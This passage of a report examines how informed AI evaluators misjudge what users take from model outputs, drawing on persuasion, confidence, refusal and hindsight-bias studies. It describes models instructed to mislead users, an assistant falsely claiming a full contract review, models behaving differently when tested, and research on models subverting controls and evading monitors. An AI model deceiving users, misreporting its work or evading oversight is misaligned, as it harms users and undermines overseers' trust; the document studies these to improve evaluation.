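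Most participants called the manipulative advisors helpful. The shares ranged from 76% to 87% across advisors and scenario types, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor in the financial scenarios and 87.2% in the emotional ones. But some participants mentioned, unprompted, that the advisor might have an ulterior motive.

The list of tactics made no clear difference to the main results. A red-teamer who had read both sets of instructions might well have expected the advisor with the tactics to be more dangerous, and might have spent most of their time on it. This is a guess, since nobody asked red-teamers, but it illustrates how knowing how outputs were produced could mislead a tester about which ones deserve attention.

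Preferences also moved slightly in the wrong direction after conversations with the neutral advisor. A tester who only compared the manipulated users' preferences before and after would overestimate the effect of the hidden objective, because some of the change happened without it.

The results are limited even as evidence about users. Participants made hypothetical choices for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose. The study also recorded their preferences, not their beliefs, and someone could understand exactly what the subscription costs and still come to prefer that tracker. The 38-point shift is therefore not the share of people who formed a false belief.

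Expert users may not notice such steering, even if testers assume they would. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians who worked in neurocritical care make decisions about anonymized cases from that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer toward correct options and the other to steer toward harmful ones. The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the first and 49% of the time with the second, and more clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study said they suspected systematic steering.

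A red-teamer who knew the harmful target would probably see the steering in many turns of those transcripts. The physicians were thinking about a patient and had no reason to look for it.

Asking users afterward whether an AI influenced them would not reliably correct a tester's mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, but when they later had to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent argued honestly for its options, so this is evidence of unrecognized influence, not of deception.

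### Raising and lowering belief

Of these sources, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of false belief itself. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automatic fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false, so most participants whose belief increased had been misled.

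In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second, the standard version had nearly the same effects (11.9 and 12.9). People who talked to the promoting model rated its arguments slightly stronger than others rated the debunking model's, and did not see it as significantly more biased. But the paper is inconsistent about how people rated the models overall, because a pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the debunking model higher ratings.

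Costello and colleagues left out a control group with no persuasive conversation because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

In the third experiment, the model could use only accurate arguments. The increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model often ended up arguing against the theory. In conversations where it tried to promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. True statements were evidently enough to mislead some people. In the first two experiments, belief also rose by about 11 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. A red-teamer who searched those transcripts for lies would find relatively few and could easily approve them.

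The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time. A separate AI evaluator read each model's first substantive reply and judged whether the model was trying to persuade in the assigned direction. This judgment resembles one a red-teamer might make, so the results allow a rough comparison of whether the model tried to mislead, how many false claims it made, and how users' beliefs changed.

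| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

The attempt verdict clearly separates GPT-5.2 from the others. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell. Among the three models that usually complied, however, the ranking by share of false claims is the exact reverse of the ranking by effect on belief. Claude had the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. This could be chance, since there are only three models and the confidence intervals for their effects overlap. Gemini also tried less often, which would lower its average effect. But the table doesn't support the idea that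 the transcripts with the most false claims mislead people most.

Changes in belief were also a poor predictor of what people would share. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After talking to Claude, Grok or Gemini in promoting mode, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A tester who correctly predicted that a conversation would mislead people could still overestimate how much misinformation those people would spread.

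The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the promoting model then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief dropped to 5.8 points below its starting level.

### Users without an answer key

Outside an experiment, users rarely get such a correction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) measured how much finding out that an assistant was wrong affects people's reliance on it. Participants discussed five questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation was used to measure how much participants relied on it after that.

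Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the assistants apart. They followed an assistant 67% of the time when it had a perfect record and 21% of the time when it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

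A red-teamer is like the participants who received feedback. The tester has the answer key, sees the assistant fail, and soon stops trusting it. Many users don't have the key and have no reason to become suspicious. If testers assumed that users would grow as wary as they had, they might expect a figure closer to 21% than 48%. The experiment doesn't show that testers assume this, because its participants judged their own answers and didn't predict anyone else's.

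The questions were also unusually hard. In a preliminary study, 90 students answering without help got 47% right, about what they would have got by guessing between the two options. People should be harder to mislead about things they know well, although the physicians' results are a reason not to assume this.

Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, but a tester looking for manipulation may think a compliment from the assistant is too crude to fool any user.

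### Possible failures and their frequency

Red-teamers can reply that their job is to find failures that *could* happen, and that someone else should estimate how often they do. For some findings, this reply is sufficient. If an assistant runs only one keyword search on a contract and then says it reviewed the contract, a single transcript proves that it can make this misleading claim. The company then knows about a behavior it can fix, even if the tester is badly wrong about how many users would believe the claim.

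The experiments with hidden objectives produced the same type of finding. Sabour et al. and Costello et al. both instructed their models to mislead, so their results show what such a model can do to people, not how often models in ordinary use mislead them.

But the reply holds only if testers recognize failures when they see them. The tester who discarded the 30 omissions misjudged their frequency. He or she also threw out transcripts of possible failures, which the test was supposed to find, so the company will never learn of them.

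The reply also doesn't help a company that treats a short list of failures as evidence of safety. Suppose testers run one trap n times and report no misleading answers. If they catch every misleading answer, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate for that trap is below roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. If they catch only a fraction s of them, the limit rises to

3 / (n · s),

which is 2.5% for 300 runs when s is 0.4. This formula assumes that testers miss answers at random. If they always pass a certain type of answer because they think users will see through it, s is zero for that type, and even 3,000 clean runs would provide no information about it.

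Comparisons between models have the same weakness. A company that chose the model with the fewest reported lies would have preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to Gemini 3 Pro in the conspiracy experiment, although Claude increased false beliefs at least as much. The company could avoid part of the problem by having red-teamers record what the model did, such as "claimed a review after one search", without predicting users' reactions. It would also need to keep the transcripts that red-teamers discard, so that people who don't know about the trap can read a random sample.

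## Internal reviews of whether a model is transparent to its users

Unlike red-teamers, who look for misleading answers, internal transparency reviewers often have to approve wording meant to prevent them, such as a disclaimer or a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Knowing how the model was developed helps reviewers judge whether this wording is true, but can make it harder for them to judge whether users will understand it.

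These invented examples show what such a reviewer might have to approve for the contract assistant.

| Type of wording | Example | What the designers mean | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "Based on a search of the document" | It has not read the whole contract | It searched the contract thoroughly |
| Uncertainty phrase | "I'm fairly confident there is no termination fee" | The chance of a fee is about 30% | There is almost certainly no fee |
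| Refusal | "I'm unable to say whether the contract contains penalties" | It has not checked | The contract is unclear about penalties |
| Summary of reasoning | "Looked for termination provisions" | It ran one keyword search | It read the sections on termination |
| AI notice | "You're chatting with Max, your virtual contract specialist" | Max is an AI | Max is a person who works online |

A reviewer who has seen the tool log sees only one meaning for "search" in the disclaimer, a keyword search, so illusory transparency can make the wording look clear. A careful reviewer might still ask for the more precise "based on a keyword search of the document".

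Even the revised disclaimer may not be enough. Users need to know that the assistant looked for one phrase and that the contract could therefore contain the same fee under another name, but the disclaimer leaves them to work out the second point. The reviewer already knows about the early exit charge and may not notice the omission.

A reviewer who checks only that the disclaimer is accurate and visible avoids this mistake, but their approval is not evidence that anyone understands the disclaimer.

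### Experts and beginners

The people who know a product best can be worse at predicting how users will cope with it than people who know it less well. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), the telephone study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, Pamela Hinds asked experts, people with intermediate experience and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a task involving a telephone's voicemail. The experts underestimated the time, and their predictions were worse than the intermediate group's. OpenSesame, a training company, points out on its blog that the experts already knew everything the beginners had to do.

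Experts may differ from other people in more than their expertise. For instance, they might learn quickly and expect others to do the same. Hinds therefore ran a second study that manipulated participants' expertise, and again those with more of it made worse predictions.

One explanation is that people with intermediate experience still remember what confused them, while experts have forgotten. If so, a company reviewing its disclaimer might benefit from asking a customer who once misread it and later learned of the mistake. That person knows the intended meaning and also remembers another way to read the words. But learning to use a telephone takes many steps and some practice, while reading a disclaimer takes seconds. Hinds also measured predictions of time rather than understanding. The study gives a reason to doubt that designers are the best judges of their own wording, but it does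 not show how wrong they are likely to be.

Companies may rely on informed people anyway, because their knowledge looks like an advantage. In the puzzle experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, students choosing between predictors expected informed predictors to earn $3.43 on average and uninformed ones $2.77, but the informed predictors earned less.

### What users take from confidence wording

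A model often has a usable internal estimate of whether its answer is right, but users see only its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that estimate reaches users. For multiple-choice and trivia questions, they recorded the probability that a model assigned to its own answer and had it write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The two main experiments had 301 participants in total, all native English speakers living in the United States.

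In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

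| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The probabilities that the models gave their answers contained information about their reliability that their explanations mostly left out. A reviewer who can see that a model gave its answer a probability of 45% may find the explanation more hesitant than users do. This is an inference, since the experiment had no reviewers.

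The first experiment doesn't show that users misunderstood a message, because nobody had designed the ordinary explanations to communicate the model's confidence.

The second experiment comes closer to testing a disclaimer. Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied how much explanation followed. Participants were least confident in answers that came with "not sure" and most confident in those that came with "sure". This is encouraging for companies, because it shows that simple uncertainty phrases can shift users' confidence in the right direction. But users may not read a phrase as the probability its designers intend. They might take "somewhat sure" to mean 60% when the designers mean 80%.

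Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, which gave only the answer and the uncertainty phrase. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and the briefest responses were about nine words.

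This could be a problem for the contract assistant. Its designers might add a paragraph about how the search works to make its limits clear, and a user might instead trust the answer more because it looks thorough. But most of the extra words in the experiment argued for the model's answer, so a paragraph about limits could have a different effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, for example where a model with low confidence had written that it was not sure. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate, since a person can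 know that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. Similarly, a user who fully understands the contract disclaimer will know that there might be a hidden fee, but will still have to find it.

The questions were also harder for the models than a typical sample, because the researchers wanted a spread of confidence levels. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right. The results therefore don't show how much people overestimate these models in ordinary use, and all three models are now old.

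Newer models don't remove the problem, because their confidence estimates can be wrong. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the contract assistant puts the chance of a fee at 5% when it is really 30%, wording that accurately conveys the 5% will still leave the user with a false belief. A reviewer who approves an uncertainty phrase because it matches the model's estimate hasn't checked whether the estimate is accurate.

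### What users take from refusals

A company might program an assistant to decline questions when it isn't confident enough, hoping that users will trust its other answers more. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Each of 599 participants in the United States read 18 questions with prepared responses from an AI system. For some participants, the system answered every question. For others, it declined two or four of them. It either stated only that it was unable to answer or added a reason, which was that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

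Participants thought the system that sometimes refused was less confident when it refused than when it answered. But they rated its answers as no more accurate or confident than those of the system that never refused. This result does not support a developer's expectation that users will take refusals as a sign of quality control.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognize caution as discernment. But the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment. Half of the answers were false in every version, so a participant who trusted the refusing system more would have been mistaken. Participants could also judge each answer on its content. They might react differently to a system whose refusals did remove its worst answers, especially if they used it for months.

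A reviewer can still learn from the experiment that users who see a few refusals may not work out that the assistant has a confidence threshold. The wording of the refusals doesn't mention one. If the threshold is real, the company could state it directly, as Nahar and colleagues suggest for some specialized systems.

Satisfaction scores would be a poor way to choose between refusal wordings. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. A company that relied on satisfaction scores might adopt the wording with a reason because people liked it better, without finding out what they thought the reason meant.

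Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues asked developers to predict what participants would believe. Their results show gaps between what a system's designers might want to convey and what users take from it, but not whether the designers would have predicted those gaps. The studies could easily have tested this. Before the refusal experiment, for example, the people who design refusals at AI companies could have predicted how accurate participants would think the remaining answers were. Without comparing such predictions with participants' actual judgments, nobody can calculate a projection weight for transparency reviewers.

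### Two legal standards

The law in the United States and the European Union already makes the reader's understanding the test for some kinds of wording.

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under the Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The Commission considers the net impression of the whole message, so a message can be deceptive even if a sentence in it is accurate on its own. According to the statement, fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

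The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. According to the policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understood. If a company's words have two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable.

These rules would matter to a company that sells the contract assistant. Suppose 30% of renters take "based on a search of the document" to mean that the assistant went through every page. A reviewer with a projection weight of 0.5 expects only 15% to make this mistake, and may decide that 15% is not a significant minority. The policy statement doesn't say what percentage counts as significant, so the reviewer has no threshold to compare the estimate with.

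The standard also depends on the audience. If a company aims a message at a particular group, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and it expects doctors to understand a drug advertisement better than the general public would. The same disclaimer could therefore be acceptable in a product for lawyers but deceptive in one for first-time renters. A reviewer who is a lawyer would have to judge the disclaimer by how the product's intended users would understand it.

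Under the policy statement, the Commission judges a message by how consumers understand it, but can often decide what the message implies just by reading it. It requires outside evidence, such as a survey, only where the implication is less clear. The officials who read the message usually know by then what is wrong with the product, so they are in much the same position as an informed evaluator, although they have no product of their own to defend.

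Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design those systems so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply where the fact would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use.

The person in Article 50 is a legal standard and pays reasonable attention, while the naive recipient is a real user who may be tired or new to chatbots. But even a reasonably well-informed person hasn't read the system's hidden instructions, and can know a lot about AI without knowing whether Max, the virtual contract specialist, is human. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them too.

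The exception is risky for an informed reviewer because it removes the notice altogether. Suppose Max talks to customers by telephone, and 60% of them realize that they are talking to an AI. With a projection weight of 0.5, a reviewer who knows the answer predicts

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

Article 50 doesn't specify what percentage of callers must realize they are talking to an AI for that to count as obvious, but a reviewer who expects four in five to realize it will call it obvious more readily than one who expects three in five. If only three in five do and the company leaves out the notice, the other 40% get no notice that could correct them. Overestimating how clear a notice is would be a less serious error, because the notice at least stays in place.

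The Act's description of this person closely follows a phrase from EU consumer law. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice considered egg boxes whose label advertised six kinds of grain. The hens ate all six, but those grains made up only 60% of their feed. The Court told national judges to consider what an average consumer would expect from the label. Judges could normally decide this themselves, but could order a survey if they found it particularly difficult. A judge whose own knowledge makes a label look clear may not find the question difficult, and so may not order a survey.

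Neither standard covers everything a transparency reviewer has to decide. An assistant can satisfy Article 50 by announcing that it is an AI and still mislead the user about the contract. The US standard is broader, but it applies to companies' dealings with consumers, and the law is less settled on how far each chatbot answer counts as a claim by the company.

### Independent but informed

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. This could reduce one source of bias, because employees may want a product to pass review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. It also wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and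 its own.

If the second aim succeeds, the evaluators won't be naive, because they will know what the company knows, including what a caveat was supposed to mean. They may be franker than employees about a bad disclaimer, but they must first notice that it is bad, and having no equity in the company doesn't help them do that once they have read the tool log.

A naive reader doesn't have to be independent, because naivety depends on what readers know when they reach a verdict, not on what they have to gain from it. A company can pay a hundred members of the public to read an answer and report what they now believe. The company chose and paid them, and might bury the results, but the participants still don't know what the assistant did.

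OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors. The company's protocols for them include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to unedited reasoning traces, unpublished internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce takes no payment for the work. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions in the report.

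NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will still see the reasoning traces, which are among the things most likely to change how an answer reads. They could therefore be unable to read an answer as a user would, while lacking the information to check everything OpenAI tells them.

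Much of the assessors' work doesn't require them to predict what less informed people will notice or believe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Whether training rewards such behavior is a question about the model, but the team will also examine whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. If its members judged this by reading traces they already knew contained subversion, they might find it easier to spot than a monitor would. They could avoid this by running the monitor and counting what it catches.

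Embedded assessors also write for readers who know less than they do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. The evaluators included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell where something is missing.

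### What only an insider can check

The strongest reason to keep informed reviewers is that a disclosure can be clear but false. If the contract assistant ends its answer with "I read all 40 pages", nearly every user will understand the sentence, so it would score very well on any comprehension test. Only someone with the tool log can tell that the assistant ran only one keyword search. Smyth and colleagues needed similar records to catch agents that falsely claimed complete reviews.

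In the refusal experiment, for example, some participants read that the system could not answer because it had found conflicting information. Participants had no way of knowing that Nahar and colleagues had assigned these reasons themselves. The researchers warn against treating the reasons as reports of a model's internal state. If a commercial assistant gave the same reason for every refusal, regardless of the actual cause, it could mislead users each time even if they understood the reason perfectly.

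Some disclosures concern the company's conduct rather than a single answer, such as a promise that the assistant doesn't keep uploaded contracts. Users can't check such a promise by talking to the assistant. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators with employee-like access can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, speak to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. It wrote this to promote its own program, but the point is hard to dispute.

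Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even experts can't learn enough by testing a finished model from outside. Serious problems may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. An assistant could therefore describe its work honestly in a transparency review and less honestly to customers. Records of real conversations would help reveal the difference, but outsiders don't normally have them.

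A review also needs informed reviewers to decide what users should understand. Someone who has seen the log and the contract has to write down that users should know the assistant searched for one phrase and could have missed a fee with another name. The reviewer can do this without predicting how many users will learn it from the disclaimer.

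## Warnings, perspective-taking and feedback

Some checks need people who have seen the tool log, so a company may want to keep its informed evaluators and improve their predictions. It could tell them to imagine being the user, warn them about the bias, remind them what the user doesn't know, or show them how users responded. Psychologists have tested versions of all four, though not on people who evaluate AI models. They have also tried payment and trading, which had mixed results in Camerer and colleagues' earnings experiments.

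### Imagining the user

Most people expect perspective-taking to improve their understanding of others. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of social understanding to 336 online workers. About 68% predicted that people would score higher if told to take the other person's perspective.

The researchers then ran 24 experiments comparing people who did and didn't receive that instruction. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photographed face, telling real smiles from fake ones, or spotting lies. In the other nine, they mostly predicted the opinions and tastes of a spouse or of someone they had just met.

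In the tests with strangers, people who received the instruction reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective and took longer to answer, but they were not more accurate. In a pooled analysis of these experiments and a 25th, the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations. Few of the individual experiments found a significant drop, so the evidence that the instruction doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

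Four of the experiments also included the story about Vicki's violin, where the instruction did reduce the bias. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container rated Vicki 4 to 11 percentage points less likely to look there first if they had been told to put themselves in her shoes.

These results are compatible because a bias is a consistent lean in one direction, and removing it doesn't always make a judgment more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything. Couples tend to have similar views, so discouraging them from projecting their own would have removed useful evidence. In the violin story, the researchers already know that Vicki lacks the information, so relying on it less has to make judgments about her more accurate, even if people learn nothing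 new about her.

AI evaluators are closer to the violin case, since users really haven't seen the tool log. The 25 experiments therefore don't show that imagining the user is useless to them. But even a complete correction of the bias may leave most of the error in place. The error in a set of estimates has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose three answers mislead 10%, 50% and 90% of users, and an evaluator estimates 30% for each. The estimates are 20 points too low on average, which accounts for 400 of the mean squared error of 1,467. The evaluator then imagines being the user and raises all three estimates to 50%. The average error is now zero, but the mean squared error only falls to 1,067, because the evaluator still can't tell which answers mislead more users.

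An evaluation team could reasonably add the instruction to its guidelines, since doing so takes almost no effort and may raise estimates that are too low. But the team shouldn't expect the instruction to make evaluators better at identifying which answers mislead people.

### Asking instead of imagining

In their final experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining another person's view with asking about it. The 104 couples in the experiment had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris." Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

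| What the predictor did first | Exactly correct, out of 20 | Number they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about half the statements got better at predicting the answers to that half, but not to the rest. The statements were designed to be unrelated, so an answer to one gave little information about the others. Questions about AI outputs may be more closely related. An evaluator who learns that users take "reviewed" to mean "read in full" can probably make a better guess about "checked", but may learn nothing about how users interpret a refusal.

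Predictors also had little sense of how well they were doing. Those who asked about everything got more than twice as many answers right as those who imagined their partner's day, but the two groups rated themselves about equally confident. If evaluators are similar, a team can't find out which method works by asking evaluators which one felt most helpful.

Another way to learn about someone's view is to look at what they are looking at. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), Zhou, Majka and Epley asked participants to predict a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Participants who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate than those who watched the stranger's face, and those who watched the face overestimated their accuracy.

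This is a reason to have evaluators read an answer in the product, exactly as the user would see it, rather than in a spreadsheet next to the log. But participants who looked at the pictures were in much the same position as the stranger, whereas an evaluator who opens the chat window after reading the log sees the user's screen but still knows things the user doesn't.

### Reminders and warnings

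A company could also remind evaluators what users don't know. *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of reminder with stories about ambiguous messages.

In the first experiment, 229 employees of a Dutch banking organization read two e-mails from Tom to June, one about the "marvelous" restaurant. Half of the employees first read a profile of June, a keen mountaineer, and answered four questions about what she would choose, such as skydiving or a brewery visit. All the employees then rated how June would take each e-mail, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). They expected her to hear more sarcasm when they knew Tom's experience had been bad. The difference was 0.89 points without the profile and 1.03 with it, so getting to know June didn't help. Companies that give evaluators a profile of a typical user may see just as little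 benefit.

The second experiment used more direct reminders. In it, 211 students listened to 12 answering-machine messages from Tom like those in the study by Epley and colleagues. Before each judgment, one group answered two questions about the friend who received the message, including whether she knew what had happened to Tom. Anyone who got this wrong saw the correct answer. Another group answered questions about what Tom thought.

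The last column of the table gives a rough projection weight, which is each gap divided by the 3.30-point gap for Tom's intention.

| What students judged | Tom had a bad experience | Tom had a good experience | Gap | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's intention | 5.77 | 2.47 | 3.30 | |
| Friend's interpretation, no reminder | 4.28 | 3.37 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Friend's interpretation, after questions about the friend | 4.10 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
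| Friend's interpretation, after questions about Tom | 4.68 | 3.11 | 1.57 | 0.48 |

Students in the reminder group answered an average of 22.3 of their 24 questions correctly, so they knew that the friend was uninformed, but they still expected her to hear what they heard. The small increase in the gap after questions about the friend was not statistically significant. Questions about Tom's view may have made the bias worse, but only one of the two analyses showed this.

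A note on the rating form saying "users cannot see the tool log" would probably do little, since evaluators already know this. They have trouble working out how the answer reads to someone without the log. The result for questions about Tom, though weak, is also a reason not to have evaluators summarize the model's reasoning just before they predict what users will think.

General warnings about the bias haven't worked well either. In *Perceived Informativeness of Facts* (1977), Fischhoff found that neither telling people about hindsight bias nor urging them to work harder got rid of it. Keysar and Henly's warning to their speakers also failed.

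Considering alternatives has a better record, and Roese and Vohs treat it as the more promising remedy in their 2012 review of research on hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. These participants then estimated the probability they would have given each diagnosis had they not been told the answer. Fewer showed the bias if they first had to write down one reason supporting each diagnosis.

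The method can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Listing ten was hard and increased hindsight bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

An evaluator could do the equivalent by writing down one or two other ways a user could understand the answer before estimating how many users it misleads. For example, a user could take "I reviewed the contract" to mean that the assistant read all 40 pages or that it looked for the relevant section. This could plausibly reduce the bias somewhat. But the hindsight studies asked people about their own earlier judgment, not another person's, and an evaluator who has read the log may not think of the reading that most users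 have.

### Showing evaluators their mistakes

The students in the reminder experiment never learned that their predictions were wrong. Damen and colleagues gave participants this feedback in two experiments published in 2021.

The first had 142 students, who heard the same kind of messages and rated how the friend would take each one, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). They then read a short text and rated the same message again. For 47 students, the text was feedback on their accuracy, ranging from "You are completely right!" to "You are completely wrong!" Another 47 read what the friend did next. After a message about a dance class, for example, Eileen cycled home and planned to look for her dancing shoes, which showed that she had taken Tom's praise as sincere. The other 48 read an irrelevant passage about Eileen's dinner.

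The first two columns of results cover only the stories in which Tom was sarcastic. The last column shows how much more sarcasm students still expected the friend to hear in these stories than in the sincere ones.

| Feedback | First rating | Second rating | Gap remaining at second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| Told how accurate they were | 2.68 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| Shown the friend's reaction | 3.91 | 1.58 | 0.00 |

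Under the researchers' scoring, both kinds of feedback greatly improved the second rating. Damen and colleagues emphasize that only the friend's reaction removed the bias completely. But the students who received it had just read how the friend took the message, so their second rating mostly tested whether they had understood what they read.

A company would care more about the first ratings, because its evaluators have to judge new outputs. The first ratings were averaged over several stories, so most were made after feedback on earlier ones. Students who were told how accurate they had been gave first ratings about 1.8 standard deviations lower than students without feedback. For students who saw the friends' reactions, the difference was about half a standard deviation and not statistically significant. These students corrected their view of each story but largely repeated the mistake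 on the next one.

The second experiment tested whether the improvement came only from rating each message twice. Ninety new students rated each message once, after reading either the friend's reaction or the irrelevant passage. Across these students and the matching groups from the first experiment, the average rating was 1.58 with the reaction and 3.91 without it. Rating the message once or twice made no significant difference. Students with feedback always read the friend's reaction before rating, so this experiment adds no evidence about whether the lesson carries over to new stories.

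The benefit of accuracy feedback is also hard to interpret, because the correct answer was always 1. Students could do well by learning to answer "sincere" every time, and the researchers suspect that the feedback taught people how to do the task. Camerer and colleagues' students couldn't use a shortcut like this, and feedback didn't measurably help them.

The scoring may have been wrong. The researchers counted 1 as correct because the friend had no reason to suspect sarcasm. But when they prepared the recordings used in both the 2020 and 2021 studies, they played them to students who knew nothing about Tom's experiences. These listeners rated the messages about 3.5 on average, near the middle of the scale. They hadn't read the stories either, and that context might have made the messages sound more sincere. Still, students who learned to answer 1 or 2 may have ended up further from how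 a real friend would interpret the messages than students who got no feedback.

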